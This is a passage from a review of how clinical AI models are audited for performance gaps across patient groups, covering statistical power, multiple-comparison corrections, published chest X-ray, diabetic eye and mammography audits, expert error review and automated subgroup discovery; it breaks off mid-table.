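The same difficulty arises in much larger datasets. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity in clinical AI* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) used 50,650 intensive-care admissions to look for the patient groups in which two models that predict death in hospital differed most in AUROC. These gaps are between models within a group, not between groups, but the loss of power is much the same. Of the groups defined by one attribute, 75% had enough patients for an adequate test. This fell to 31% for combinations of two attributes and to zero for combinations of three. The group with the highest estimated priority, heart patients aged 80 and over, had 581 admissions, which was too few for an adequate test.

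### The cost of testing many groups

Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. At the usual 5% level, two groups that perform alike have a 5% chance of showing a significant difference. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. With 158, the number of groups in Adu Bonsu's study, an auditor should expect about eight false alarms. The gap between the best and worst groups also tends to widen by chance as the number of groups grows.

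The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.25%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses this correction, comparing each group with all other patients.

The correction reduces the chance of finding real gaps. A comparison that had 80% power on its own has about 41% power after correction for 20 comparisons and about 21% after correction for 158. Restoring 80% power would take 1.9 times as many patients in each group for 20 comparisons and 2.5 times as many for 158, so the number of patients needed grows much more slowly than the number of comparisons. Dividing patients into smaller groups is usually a greater obstacle than the correction, because adding a third attribute can easily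 cut a group to a fifth or a tenth of its size.

Some auditors, including Roy and colleagues, use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps, rather than the chance of any false alarm. It usually finds more real gaps, but in simulations reported in *A new multitest correction (SGoF) that increases its statistical power*, both methods lost power as the number of tests increased.

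A group can be too small to provide conclusive evidence of bias, however large the disparity, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates the minimum size needed. Suppose a model flags half of all patients but none of the four patients in some small group. Chance would produce this result one time in 16, or about 6%, so it would not be significant at the 5% level, although the same result with five patients would be. After a Bonferroni correction for 158 comparisons, the group would need at least 12 patients, and the model would still have to flag none of them.

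Small groups can also generate false alarms if the statistical method assumes large samples. In Adu Bonsu's simulations of groups of 25 patients, the procedure falsely flagged a difference between two equally good models 61% of the time. In the real data, the ranking of the 158 groups had almost no correlation (0.03) with the size of the gaps in a separate set of patients. An auditor who investigated the groups at the top of such a list would mostly be investigating chance differences.

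Auditors also cannot demand equal performance for every definable group. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model fails completely on one group, the people it gets wrong. They therefore propose checking only groups that are reasonably large and that a simple rule can define. That still leaves many groups, since ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations and each further attribute doubles the number. With enough data, auditors can estimate performance reliably across all the larger groups at once, but it is hard to find the group with the worst performance without checking them all. Kearns and colleagues proved that no efficient method is likely to succeed in every case, although ordinary machine-learning methods often work in practice.

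## Audits of real patient data by age, sex and race

Despite these statistical limits, some audits have included enough patients to measure gaps in a model's performance by age, sex and race with reasonable precision. The gaps in sensitivity range from negligible to nearly 30 percentage points, and some gaps in false-alarm rates are larger. These gaps have been harder to explain than to measure, as a dispute over a 2021 study of chest X-rays shows.

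### Early studies of chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model performs worse on the sex with fewer images in its training data. They used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled for 14 diseases. They trained the same kind of neural network on images of men only, women only, and both sexes in different proportions. The male and female sets contained equal numbers of cases of each disease, so differences in prevalence could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and computed the AUROC for men and women separately.

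Models trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. Even when the scarcer sex made up a quarter of the training images, the average AUROC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set, half female and half male. The balanced set worked about as well for each sex as a set made up entirely of that sex. The pattern also appeared with two other network designs and in CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital.

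The experiment shows that unbalanced training data can create a sex gap, but most of the imbalances tested were more extreme than those in the original collections. Men account for 56.5% of the NIH images and about 60% of CheXpert. A sex gap can have other causes, such as chest drains being more common in one sex's images.

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, examined a particularly harmful error, in which a model labels a sick patient healthy. The team trained models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and all three combined (707,626 images). The models learned to predict the label "no finding", meaning that none of the listed diseases is present. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a disease whom the model labels "no finding".

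In MIMIC-CXR, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Only this collection, of the three, had data on race and insurance. Combining attributes often widened the gaps. For instance, Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and the combined data.

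In the NIH data, the rates were instead highest among men and patients over 80. The test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses that its researchers are studying. Either might explain the reversal, but the reversal still shows that a gap found in one hospital may not exist in another.

### The dispute over missed diagnoses

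The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were biased toward labeling these patients healthy, since a model that was simply less accurate for them would make more errors of both kinds.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, replied that differences in prevalence could produce the same pattern. The 2021 study used one threshold for everyone. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had the "no finding" label, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. A model trained on these data will tend to give younger women higher "no finding" scores, much as the Korean stroke model gave older patients higher stroke scores, so it will clear more of those who are sick. If this is the cause,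 developers can correct it by adjusting the thresholds or reweighting the training data.

Bernhardt and colleagues also questioned the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. When other researchers compared some of the CheXpert labels with radiologists' own annotations, "no finding" had an F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity) of only 0.76 out of 1. Random errors make an audit less reliable, but systematic errors are worse. If doctors overlook a disease more often in Black patients, the test labels will contain the same mistakes as the training labels, because both came from the same reports. A model that repeats the doctors' mistakes will look accurate, while one that detects the overlooked disease will appear to raise false alarms. Solving this problem would require labeling the images again, not adding more patients.

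A second letter in the same journal, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), raised the related problem of other differences between the groups.

*Diagnosis* (Lee, 2022), a news item in *The Pathologist*, summarises the original team's reply. The team agreed with several points about prevalence, biased training data and the automatic labels, but maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before using such models in clinics.

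In their original paper, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had also anticipated the proposal to give each group its own threshold. They pointed out that thresholds for small groups would be imprecise, that the number of thresholds would multiply with each added attribute, and that a hospital would need to know every patient's group. They also argued that rates of missed disease should be equal even when prevalence differs between groups, because wrongly clearing a sick patient harms that patient regardless of how common the disease is in their group.

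If the objection about thresholds is right, the remedy is different, but the number of patients missed is the same. The objection about labels is more serious because it means that number may be wrong. The study is therefore good evidence that one threshold can produce very different error rates in different groups, but weaker evidence that the models were worse at recognising disease in under-served patients.

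The gaps persist in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examined a model trained on images paired with text. On MIMIC-CXR, its underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20%. Both groups had more than 25,000 images, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the study used the same "no finding" label and is open to the same objections.

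A 2024 study, described in Lab Manager's *AI Medical Image Analyses Can Be Biased*, found that the models best at predicting a patient's race, sex or age from an X-ray also had the largest performance gaps between groups. The researchers narrowed the gaps for patients at the Boston hospital that supplied the training data. When they tested the corrected models on data from other hospitals, some had large gaps again.

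### Eight products in the English diabetic eye programme

The chest X-ray studies tested models that researchers had built themselves. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested eight commercial products on patients from a national screening programme. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In England, up to three trained graders examine photographs of each patient's eyes and refer the more serious cases to a hospital. The products would clear low-risk patients so that graders could concentrate on the rest.

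The team ran every product on images from 201,438 screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022. Of these visits, 32% were by white patients, 39% by South Asian patients and 17% by Black patients. The team treated the final human grade as the correct answer. It had calculated that it needed about 200,000 visits to estimate sensitivity for the most severe disease with similar precision in the three main ethnic groups.

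The products caught between 95.8% and 99.8% of cases of the two more severe grades of retinopathy. Each product's sensitivity typically varied by less than 2 percentage points across groups of age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation, though by up to 7 points in the older age groups.

However, about three-quarters of the 24,479 cases that needed referral were milder, and some products had much larger gaps in these cases. The table shows three of the eight products and leaves out images that the human graders could not grade. "Flagged without referable disease" is the share of patients who did not need referral but whom the software flagged.

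| Product and measure | White | Black | South Asian | Under 30 | 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi: sensitivity | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 79.4% | 88.9% |
| DRISTi: flagged without referable disease | 54.4% | 37.8% | 38.5% | 27.2% | 66.4% |
| EyeArt: sensitivity | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| EyeArt: flagged without referable disease | 35.8% | 48.1% | 39.7% | 44.6% | 56.2% |
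| MONA: sensitivity | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 90.2% | 76.2% |
| MONA: flagged without referable disease | 10.0% | 16.3% | 15.1% | 14.4% | 16.9% |

The English programme considers a human grader adequate only if their sensitivity is above 85%. DRISTi's overall sensitivity of 87.2% would meet that standard, but its sensitivity for Black patients would not. It also flagged a far smaller share of Black patients who did not need referral. Because both rates are lower for Black patients, DRISTi may simply be giving them lower scores, as in the dispute over chest X-rays.

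MONA's age gap is different because the software caught fewer cases among the oldest patients than among the youngest and also raised slightly more false alarms. A shift in scores could not cause both, so the software was probably worse at telling sick from healthy in older people, unless their disease was also milder. Rudnicka and colleagues attribute the lower performance in the oldest group to poor images, because cataracts and small pupils make the retina harder to photograph. Human graders in two London programmes had similar trouble. The first grader correctly referred 99.4% of the youngest patients with the most urgent form of the disease, but 91.7% of those aged 75 and over.

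If image quality is the cause, age is a proxy for it, and an auditor could measure image quality directly. The size of the gap also depends on whether the audit includes ungradable images. When the team included patients whose images the human graders could not grade, and who therefore needed a referral, MONA's sensitivity fell to 59.1% in the oldest group and 87.4% in the youngest, which doubled the gap from 14 percentage points to 28.

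EyeArt's sensitivity was nearly equal across the groups, but it flagged 48.1% of Black patients who did not need referral, compared with 35.8% of white ones. Some of these patients had mild retinopathy, which the software is meant to detect, so part of the difference may reflect how common mild disease is in each group. But even among patients with no visible retinopathy, false alarm rates differed across groups by 0.5 to 44 percentage points, depending on the product.

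The team invited 25 companies, and these eight volunteered. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that others may have declined for fear of poor results, so products on the market could have larger gaps than these.

### Age and image features in mammography

Mammography is well suited to testing whether age and race or features visible in the image account for more of a model's errors, because radiologists routinely record those features for the same patients. They grade breast density from A (almost entirely fatty) to D (extremely dense) and describe suspicious findings such as calcifications (small deposits of calcium).

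Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*, tested a Lunit product that reads three-dimensional mammograms. Three of the authors work for Lunit. They used 163,449 screening exams from four Emory University hospitals in Atlanta, with 1,368 cancers found at screening. The overall AUROC was 0.91, and the team found no significant differences by race, ethnicity or age.

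The result is particularly reassuring for Black women, who made up only 4% of the patients in the product's training data but accounted for 46% of the Emory exams and 653 of the cancers. The audit provides much less evidence about Asian women, with 61 cancers, and Hispanic women, with 27.

Differences were larger when the team divided the exams by what was in the image. AUROC was 0.85 for non-invasive cancers and 0.80 where radiologists had recorded calcifications, which were involved in 627 of the 1,368 cancers. Part of the drop for calcifications is probably because the cancer-free images in that subgroup were more likely to look suspicious, making them harder to distinguish from cancers. Among exams without a screen-detected cancer, about 32% of those with calcifications had led to a biopsy, compared with 2.4% overall.

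In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison, also with Emory data. Their research model separated small mammogram patches that radiologists had marked as suspicious from normal ones. The test set had 13,390 patches from 5,404 patients.

| Division | Highest sensitivity | Lowest sensitivity | Gap |
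|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 93.2% (60–70) | 92.2% (under 50) | 1.0 points |
| Race | 93.8% (other) | 91.8% (white) | 2.0 points |
| Breast density | 94.2% (B) | 89.9% (D) | 4.3 points |
| Type of finding | 94.9% (mass) | 81.0% (architectural distortion) | 13.9 points |

Architectural distortion is breast tissue that looks pulled out of its normal pattern without a visible lump. The model missed 19% of these patches, compared with 5% of masses. An audit by age alone would have shown a gap of only one percentage point.

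Breast density tends to fall with age, so a difference between age groups may be due to density. Woo and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. The risk of a false alarm was 1.9 times as high for density C and 2.5 times as high for density D as for the reference category. Neither age nor race significantly predicted false alarms once density was included.

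The researchers had matched normal patches to suspicious ones by race, density and other characteristics, which may have reduced the demographic gaps. The study is also limited because the task was to recognise what radiologists considered suspicious, not to diagnose cancer, and only 175 of the test patches contained cancer.

Age still matters when a clinic sets a threshold. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) found that three AI systems all performed significantly better in women over 70 than in women aged 40 to 49. Setting the thresholds using only the younger group and applying them to the whole screening population increased the number of cancers detected by 19% to 36%, but increased the false-positive rate by 130% to 232%. Breast density might explain some of this age difference. Even so, a clinic that ignored age could recall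 far more healthy women than it expected.

An image feature may also be missing from the usual structured fields. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) studied how Transpara, a mammography product, performed at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore in women with previous breast surgery or with biopsy clips, tiny metal markers that doctors leave in the breast. The team identified these women by searching the text of 24,427 radiology reports for keywords.

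Among women without cancer, Transpara gave its highest risk rating to 2.7% of those with neither feature, 5.9% of those with previous surgery and 6.2% of those with only a clip. A split by age would barely have revealed the problem with clips, because women with only a clip were 62 on average and those with neither feature were 60. If clips were 5 percentage points more common in older women than in younger ones, the 3.5-point difference in false alarms would add less than 0.2 points to the gap in false alarms between the age groups.

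The clips may not have caused the whole difference, because women in both groups also had denser breasts. The paper describes sensitivity as "preserved", at about 90% in each group when intermediate ratings also count as positive. But these estimates are based on 21 cancers in the surgery group and 20 in the clip group, and the confidence intervals run from about 70% to 97%.

### What a recorded attribute stands for

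An entry such as "female" can mean different things in different datasets. According to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, patients reported their own sex in MIMIC-CXR and the NIH collection, while clinicians assigned it in CheXpert. Neither method necessarily records sex at birth. Larrazabal and colleagues used the word "gender" because the NIH dataset did, but noted that "sex" may be more accurate, since X-rays reflect anatomy. The distinction will make no difference for most patients, but an auditor may not be able to infer from a transgender patient's entry which anatomical features to expect in the image.

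Datasets also differ in how they record age. MIMIC-CXR gives each patient's age at their first admission, while CheXpert and the NIH collection give it at the time of the scan. The MIMIC-CXR images span 2011 to 2016, so a patient who returned for later X-rays could be several years older than their recorded age and belong in a different age band.

Race and ethnicity are harder still to interpret. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that they are partly social categories with unclear boundaries, and that how people describe themselves can vary with age and social circumstances. They are also poor substitutes for physical traits. Rudnicka and colleagues examined ethnicity partly because pigment in the retina might affect image quality, much as skin pigment affects pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen. But people in the same ethnic group can have very different amounts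 of pigment. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging* (2025) instead measures pigmentation from the photograph, and concludes that "ethnicity is not biology". The same problem arises in dermatology, where an audit by race cannot replace one by skin tone.

Wrong entries usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose that an auditor compares two groups and that some people in each belong in the other. If the errors are unrelated to how well the model works,

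observed gap = true gap × (1 − e₁ − e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of each recorded group who are in the wrong one. If both are 10%, a true gap of 5 points shrinks to 4. Published error rates for these entries are hard to find, so auditors seldom know how large a correction to make.

Missing entries are easier to count. In the Emory data, race was unknown for 4.3% of exams and ethnicity for 14.1%. Among exams that found cancer, the figures were 1.8% and 8.0%, perhaps because cancer patients have more contact with the hospital, which gives staff more chances to fill in the record. *Detection and prioritization of COVID-19 infected patients from CXR images* (2024) reports a larger gap at one participating institution, where sex and age were missing from the image headers for most patients.

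Patients with missing entries may also fare differently from the rest. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used records from 45,602 women at two London centres to test what would happen if Google's AI replaced one of the two people who read each mammogram. They saw no notable differences between the AI and human arrangements across the subgroups, but 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. They reported lower sensitivity with AI in two groups, one of which was women whose ethnicity was "not specified". Sensitivity in that group was 6.0 points lower, with an interval from 12.7 points lower to 0.6 points higher. The group had only 83 cancers, so this may be due to chance. An audit that dropped women with missing ethnicity could not have checked for this difference.

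### The case for auditing protected groups

Even if density or image quality explains more of a model's errors than age does, auditors still have a legal reason to report results by age, sex and race. Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination by age, sex and race, among other characteristics. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex and age in health programmes that receive federal money. A hospital can't tell whether its software puts one of these groups at a disadvantage unless someone compares its results across them.

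There is also a moral reason, which holds whatever the cause of a gap. DRISTi would miss about 161 of every 1,000 Black patients with referable eye disease, compared with about 90 of every 1,000 white patients. The cause could be retinal pigment, the threshold or the mix of mild and severe cases. Engineers need to know which to fix the problem, but in the meantime about 71 more Black patients per 1,000 would go without a referral. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite evidence that doctors already miss chronic lung disease more often in Black patients than in white ones, and software with a similar gap could add to the harm.

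Audits that find small gaps are useful too. Only a breakdown by race could show whether it mattered that so few Black women were in the training data for Lunit's mammography product. But a good result applies only to the version and patients tested, so hospitals need to repeat the comparison after an update or when they use the software on a different population.

When prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect model cannot have equal rates of missed disease, equal rates of false alarms and equal precision, so a hospital cannot demand equality on every metric. In the 2021 chest X-ray study, women and younger patients had higher rates of missed disease in most of the datasets. Among the patients the models cleared, however, women and younger patients were less likely to be ill than men and older patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues give priority to missed disease, particularly when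 software decides who sees a doctor first, because a wrongly cleared patient waits longer for care.

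## Expert relabelling and review of errors

Radiologists routinely grade breast density, but hospitals don't record most other features of an image, so an auditor who wants to check one needs an expert to label the images. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (released in 2019 and published in 2020), described two ways of doing this and introduced the term "hidden stratification".

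### Finer labels chosen in advance

In schema completion, an expert lists the finer classes that a single label might combine, then labels the test set with them. The label "lung cancer", for instance, covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edges. The training data need no new labels, because the aim is only to measure the model. Since the expert draws up the list in advance, a professional body could agree on one and ask every developer to report results for the same groups.

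The team tried this on a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. The model's AUROC was 0.994, close to the maximum of 1. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, classified 643 fractures by position and by how far the broken pieces had moved. The model caught 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of subtle ones, in which the bone had hardly moved.

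Both shortfalls were statistically significant, but they rest on few cases. The model missed about seven of the 81 cervical fractures and about four of the 38 subtle ones. The AUROCs for these groups did not differ significantly from the overall AUROC, so an auditor who looked only at AUROC would not have noticed either shortfall.

The differences were larger in MURA, a public collection of limb X-rays with only two labels, normal and abnormal. "Abnormal" covers fractures, bone tumours, metal implants and worn joints. A model trained on these labels had an overall AUROC of 0.91, but 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The labels partly explain this. A radiologist's rereading of the images showed that the original labels had marked only 60% of those with degenerative disease as abnormal, compared with 92% of those with fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues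 suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. They also think this particular gap is unlikely to matter to patients, because worn joints are rarely a surprise or an emergency.

### Reading the model's mistakes

In error auditing, an expert examines the images that the model got wrong and looks for a feature they share. The expert then labels the test set for that feature to measure its effect. This takes less labelling than schema completion and can reveal a group that nobody had thought to list.

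Oakden-Rayner used this method to examine the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) errors of a model that reads the NIH chest X-rays. Unusually many of the missed cases had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the test images for drains. The model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 in cases with a drain and 0.77 in cases without one. At a threshold that correctly classified half of the images without pneumothorax, the model missed 1% of the cases with a drain and 15% of those without.

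A drain means a doctor has already found the pneumothorax and begun to treat it, so software that points it out adds nothing. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, and an alert could save the patient. But 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had a drain. The overall result therefore mainly described patients who were already being treated, and the model did worst on untreated patients, who still needed the diagnosis.

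The gap may not be due entirely to the shortcut. Untreated cases are often small, and radiologists miss them too, so the model might have done worse on them even if it had ignored drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge this. Relabelling can measure the difference between the two groups but can't determine how much of it is due to each cause.

A table by age and sex could not have shown that the drain mattered, because every row would mix images with and without one. Sensitivity differed by 14 percentage points between those two kinds of image, so even if drains were 10 points more common in one sex's pneumothorax images, they would create a gap in sensitivity of only 1.4 points between the sexes.

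*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) later audited the hip-fracture model using both subgroup results and expert review of errors. The model read 400 X-rays, half of them with fractures, and beat five radiologists (AUROC 0.994 against 0.969). Its AUROC ranged only from 0.988 to 1.000 across age and sex groups. The results by fracture type showed no clear problem either, although the test included only nine subtle fractures. A radiologist then reviewed the model's ten errors and noticed several patients with abnormal bones or joints. A search of the test set found six such patients, with either Paget's disease, which distorts the bone, or a badly deformed hip. The model was wrong about half of them, compared with 2.5% of all the images.

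Three errors in six cases are compatible with a true error rate from about 12% to 88%. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the errors that drew attention to this group count towards its error rate. The audit's stated purpose is to discover possible failures rather than prove them statistically, which is reasonable as long as someone then checks for those failures in new patients.

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) recommends such a follow-up in a sufficiently large sample and turns the two methods into a procedure for hospitals and developers. Since nobody can label every feature, it suggests ranking the possible failures by severity and likelihood, and labelling the most worrying first. If a larger test confirmed the problem with deformed hips, a hospital could stop using the software on those patients, provided staff could identify them beforehand.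 The same remedy would be useless for pneumothorax, because excluding patients without a drain would exclude everyone the software might help.

### Where hidden failures are likely

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues link hidden failures in a patient group to four conditions: the group is rare, its labels are unreliable, its signs of disease are subtle, or its images lack a shortcut (which they call a spurious correlate).

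They tested the effects of rarity and poor labels on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 everyday pictures in 20 broad classes, each made up of five finer ones. They trained a model to recognise only the broad classes. In both tests, accuracy fell much more on the affected finer class than on its broad class. Removing three-quarters of the dolphins from the training data cut accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, and on marine mammals as a whole from 69% to 65%. Giving a quarter of the mountain pictures wrong labels cut accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%, and on their broad class from 87% to 82%.

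Rarity and poor labels do not alone determine how well a model detects a finding. In the limb X-rays, metal hardware was rarer than fractures and had less accurate labels, yet the model detected it far better, probably because metal is the brightest thing in an X-ray. The four conditions also overlap. In the NIH data, pneumothorax without a drain was rarer than pneumothorax with one, was harder to see, and lacked the drain as a shortcut. An expert can use the conditions to decide where to look first, but not to predict how large a gap will be.

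### A commercial product without the gap

Two years after the discovery of the drain problem, the Australian company Annalise.ai tested whether its own chest X-ray software had it. The company had trained the software to recognise 124 findings, including chest drains. The test, reported in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021), used 2,557 X-ray examinations from Australian clinics and the MIMIC-CXR collection. Three chest radiologists, who had access to the patients' earlier and later scans, labelled the examinations for pneumothorax and for features that often accompany it. They separated simple pneumothorax (166 cases) from tension pneumothorax (49 cases), an emergency in which trapped air pushes the organs in the middle of the chest to one side.

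| AUROC | Simple pneumothorax | Tension pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| No chest drain | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| No fractures | 0.979 | 0.997 |
| No air under the skin | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| Patient not upright | 0.968 | 0.995 |

The team treated a drop in AUROC of up to 0.05 as too small to matter, and every group passed. For simple pneumothorax without a drain, the confidence interval for the difference from the overall AUROC was −0.002 to +0.011. The AUROC of the model in the earlier study had dropped by 0.10, and a drop that large would have failed this test.

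However, the margin was generous. An AUROC of 0.981 means that the software ranks about 2% of pairs in the wrong order, and a drop of 0.05 would raise this to about 7%. Seah and colleagues reported only AUROC, which can hide a difference in sensitivity at a fixed threshold. Their test images came from the same population as the training images, and they call for tests elsewhere.

The company had an interest in the result. It funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors worked for it or were on secondment there. Oakden-Rayner was one of the other two. The company's website presents the study by Seah and colleagues as evidence for its software, which it now sells under the name Harrison.ai. An independent test would be stronger evidence, though these ties don't make the figures wrong.

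Even so, the study is good evidence that the failure is avoidable, because its model detected pneumothorax about as well without a drain as with one. It is weaker evidence that the finer labels were the reason, since the team did not train a second model without them for comparison. They point out that the largest drop was for patients who were not upright, the only one of the four features that the software had not learned to label. But that drop was small enough to be due to chance, and pneumothorax is harder to see when a patient is lying down.

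The drain was also already a suspected source of error by 2021. A company can train and test for a feature once someone has discovered it, but passing that test does not rule out failures that nobody has noticed. The study also illustrates how little expert labelling depends on metadata, since the team could check all the MIMIC-CXR images (43% of the total) for drains despite having no age or sex data for them.

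### Reviews of current products

Routine medical reports sometimes already contain finer labels. In the Emory audit of Lunit's mammography product, Brown-Mulry and colleagues took the type of each cancer from the pathology reports. The software detected 83% of invasive cancers but only 55% of non-invasive ones, a gap of 28 percentage points, compared with at most 10 points between age bands. Non-invasive cancers made up a third of all cancers and 56% of those the software missed. The team suspects that the software misses them more often because they often appear only as tiny calcifications, which three-dimensional mammograms may show poorly.

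Even with detailed labels, small groups soon become a problem. When the team combined race, ethnicity, breast density, type of cancer and type of finding, the 1,368 cancers fell into 215 combinations, with an average of about six cancers in each.

Other recent studies review the errors themselves. According to Liu and colleagues, the SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI guidelines for clinical trials of AI require some analysis of errors. Subtle signs come up repeatedly among the findings that software misses. In *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* (2025), radiologists who reviewed the software's misses often described the findings as "subtle", "small" or "doubtful". These descriptions are weak evidence, because it is easy to call a finding subtle after learning that the software missed it. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*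 (2026) gives firmer evidence that subtle findings are harder for software to detect, because it compares detection across lesions with different visibility scores. All three products tested detected fewer lesions as visibility fell, with the steepest drop at the lowest score.

A list of errors is also hard to interpret without the cases that the software got right. In *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* (2026), a product that looks for neck fractures on CT scans raised 14 false alarms, six of them caused by degenerative changes such as bony spurs. Many older people have such changes, so six could be a high rate or a low one, depending on how many of the scans showed them. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), two radiologists avoided this problem by reviewing everything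 the software had marked. They found that 105 of the 121 marks for microcalcifications (87%) were false alarms, compared with 29 of the 121 marks for masses (24%).

Experts can also judge how much an error matters. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025), reviewers graded the clinical significance of errors made by software that reads chest and abdominal CT scans. They classed 266 as minor, 91 as intermediate and 20 as major, eight of which were missed liver lesions. Each of these eight would count the same in a sensitivity figure as a missed harmless cyst, the most common minor error.

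Looking at the images can reveal errors among results that seem correct. Ambinder and colleagues examined 18 cancers that doctors at Johns Hopkins had found only after a negative screening mammogram. The Transpara software had rated 10 of those mammograms as intermediate or elevated risk, which counts as detection when the whole examination gets a single score. But in seven of the 10, it had marked a different part of the breast from the one with the cancer. Across all 205 cancers in the study, Transpara gave an intermediate or elevated rating to 92% and marked the cancer itself in 85%.

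All of these reviews depend on what a person can see. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists looked back at the screening images for 46 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. Software had given 19 of them a low risk score. The radiologists classed 12 of those 19 as true negatives, meaning they saw no sign of cancer on the earlier mammogram even though they knew cancer had followed, so an error audit could not find a visible cause for those misses.

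The opposite case, in which a model may respond to something in the image that people overlook, is more worrying. Liu and colleagues warn that differences too slight for a person to notice can cause a model to fail badly. A radiologist could review all the resulting errors without finding what they had in common. Partly for this reason and partly to save experts' time, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried using software to group the images.

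## How software searches for groups that fail

Subgroup discovery, also called slice discovery, uses an algorithm to search test data for groups on which a model does badly. Some programs search combinations of recorded attributes and can check thousands of groups that an auditor would not think to list. Others need only the images, the correct diagnoses and the model's predictions. They group images that look alike, and a person then has to work out what the images in a failing group have in common. A newer approach estimates missing attributes, such as age, from the image, after training on a small set of patients whose attributes are recorded.

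### Searching recorded attributes

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed a program called AFISP that searches patient records for groups on which a model performs poorly. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (2024), Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues tested it on a model that predicts which patients on ordinary hospital wards will die or unexpectedly need intensive care. They built this model to imitate one that 19 hospitals had used, so the results don't show how well the original works. The test data covered 60,998 hospital stays. AFISP could search 91 attributes: more than 80 illnesses, the patient's age and sex, and details of the hospital and the admission, such as the season.

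AFISP starts with the model's loss, which measures how far each patient's prediction was from the actual outcome. It uses the 91 attributes to estimate the average loss for patients with a given set of characteristics, then ranks all patients by that estimate. It does not rank them by their actual loss because every imperfect model has a worst 10% of predictions, and some of those are due to chance. The estimate is high only if patients with similar records also tended to get poor predictions.

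The next step is to decide how many of the worst-ranked patients to examine. The user sets a minimum acceptable performance, and AFISP finds the largest share of these patients for which the model's performance falls below it. Subbaswamy and colleagues set the minimum at an AUROC of 0.944, which a second model they had trained for comparison had achieved, and this selected the worst-ranked 10% of patients.

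An algorithm then looks for short descriptions, or rules, that separate these patients from the rest. It builds many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the attributes, and keeps the rules that recur across trees. A rule could combine up to three attributes. Finally, AFISP drops any group whose AUROC is not significantly below the minimum after a correction for multiple comparisons, or whose loss is only slightly higher than other patients'.

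This left 13 groups, including these five.

| Group | Patients | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) |
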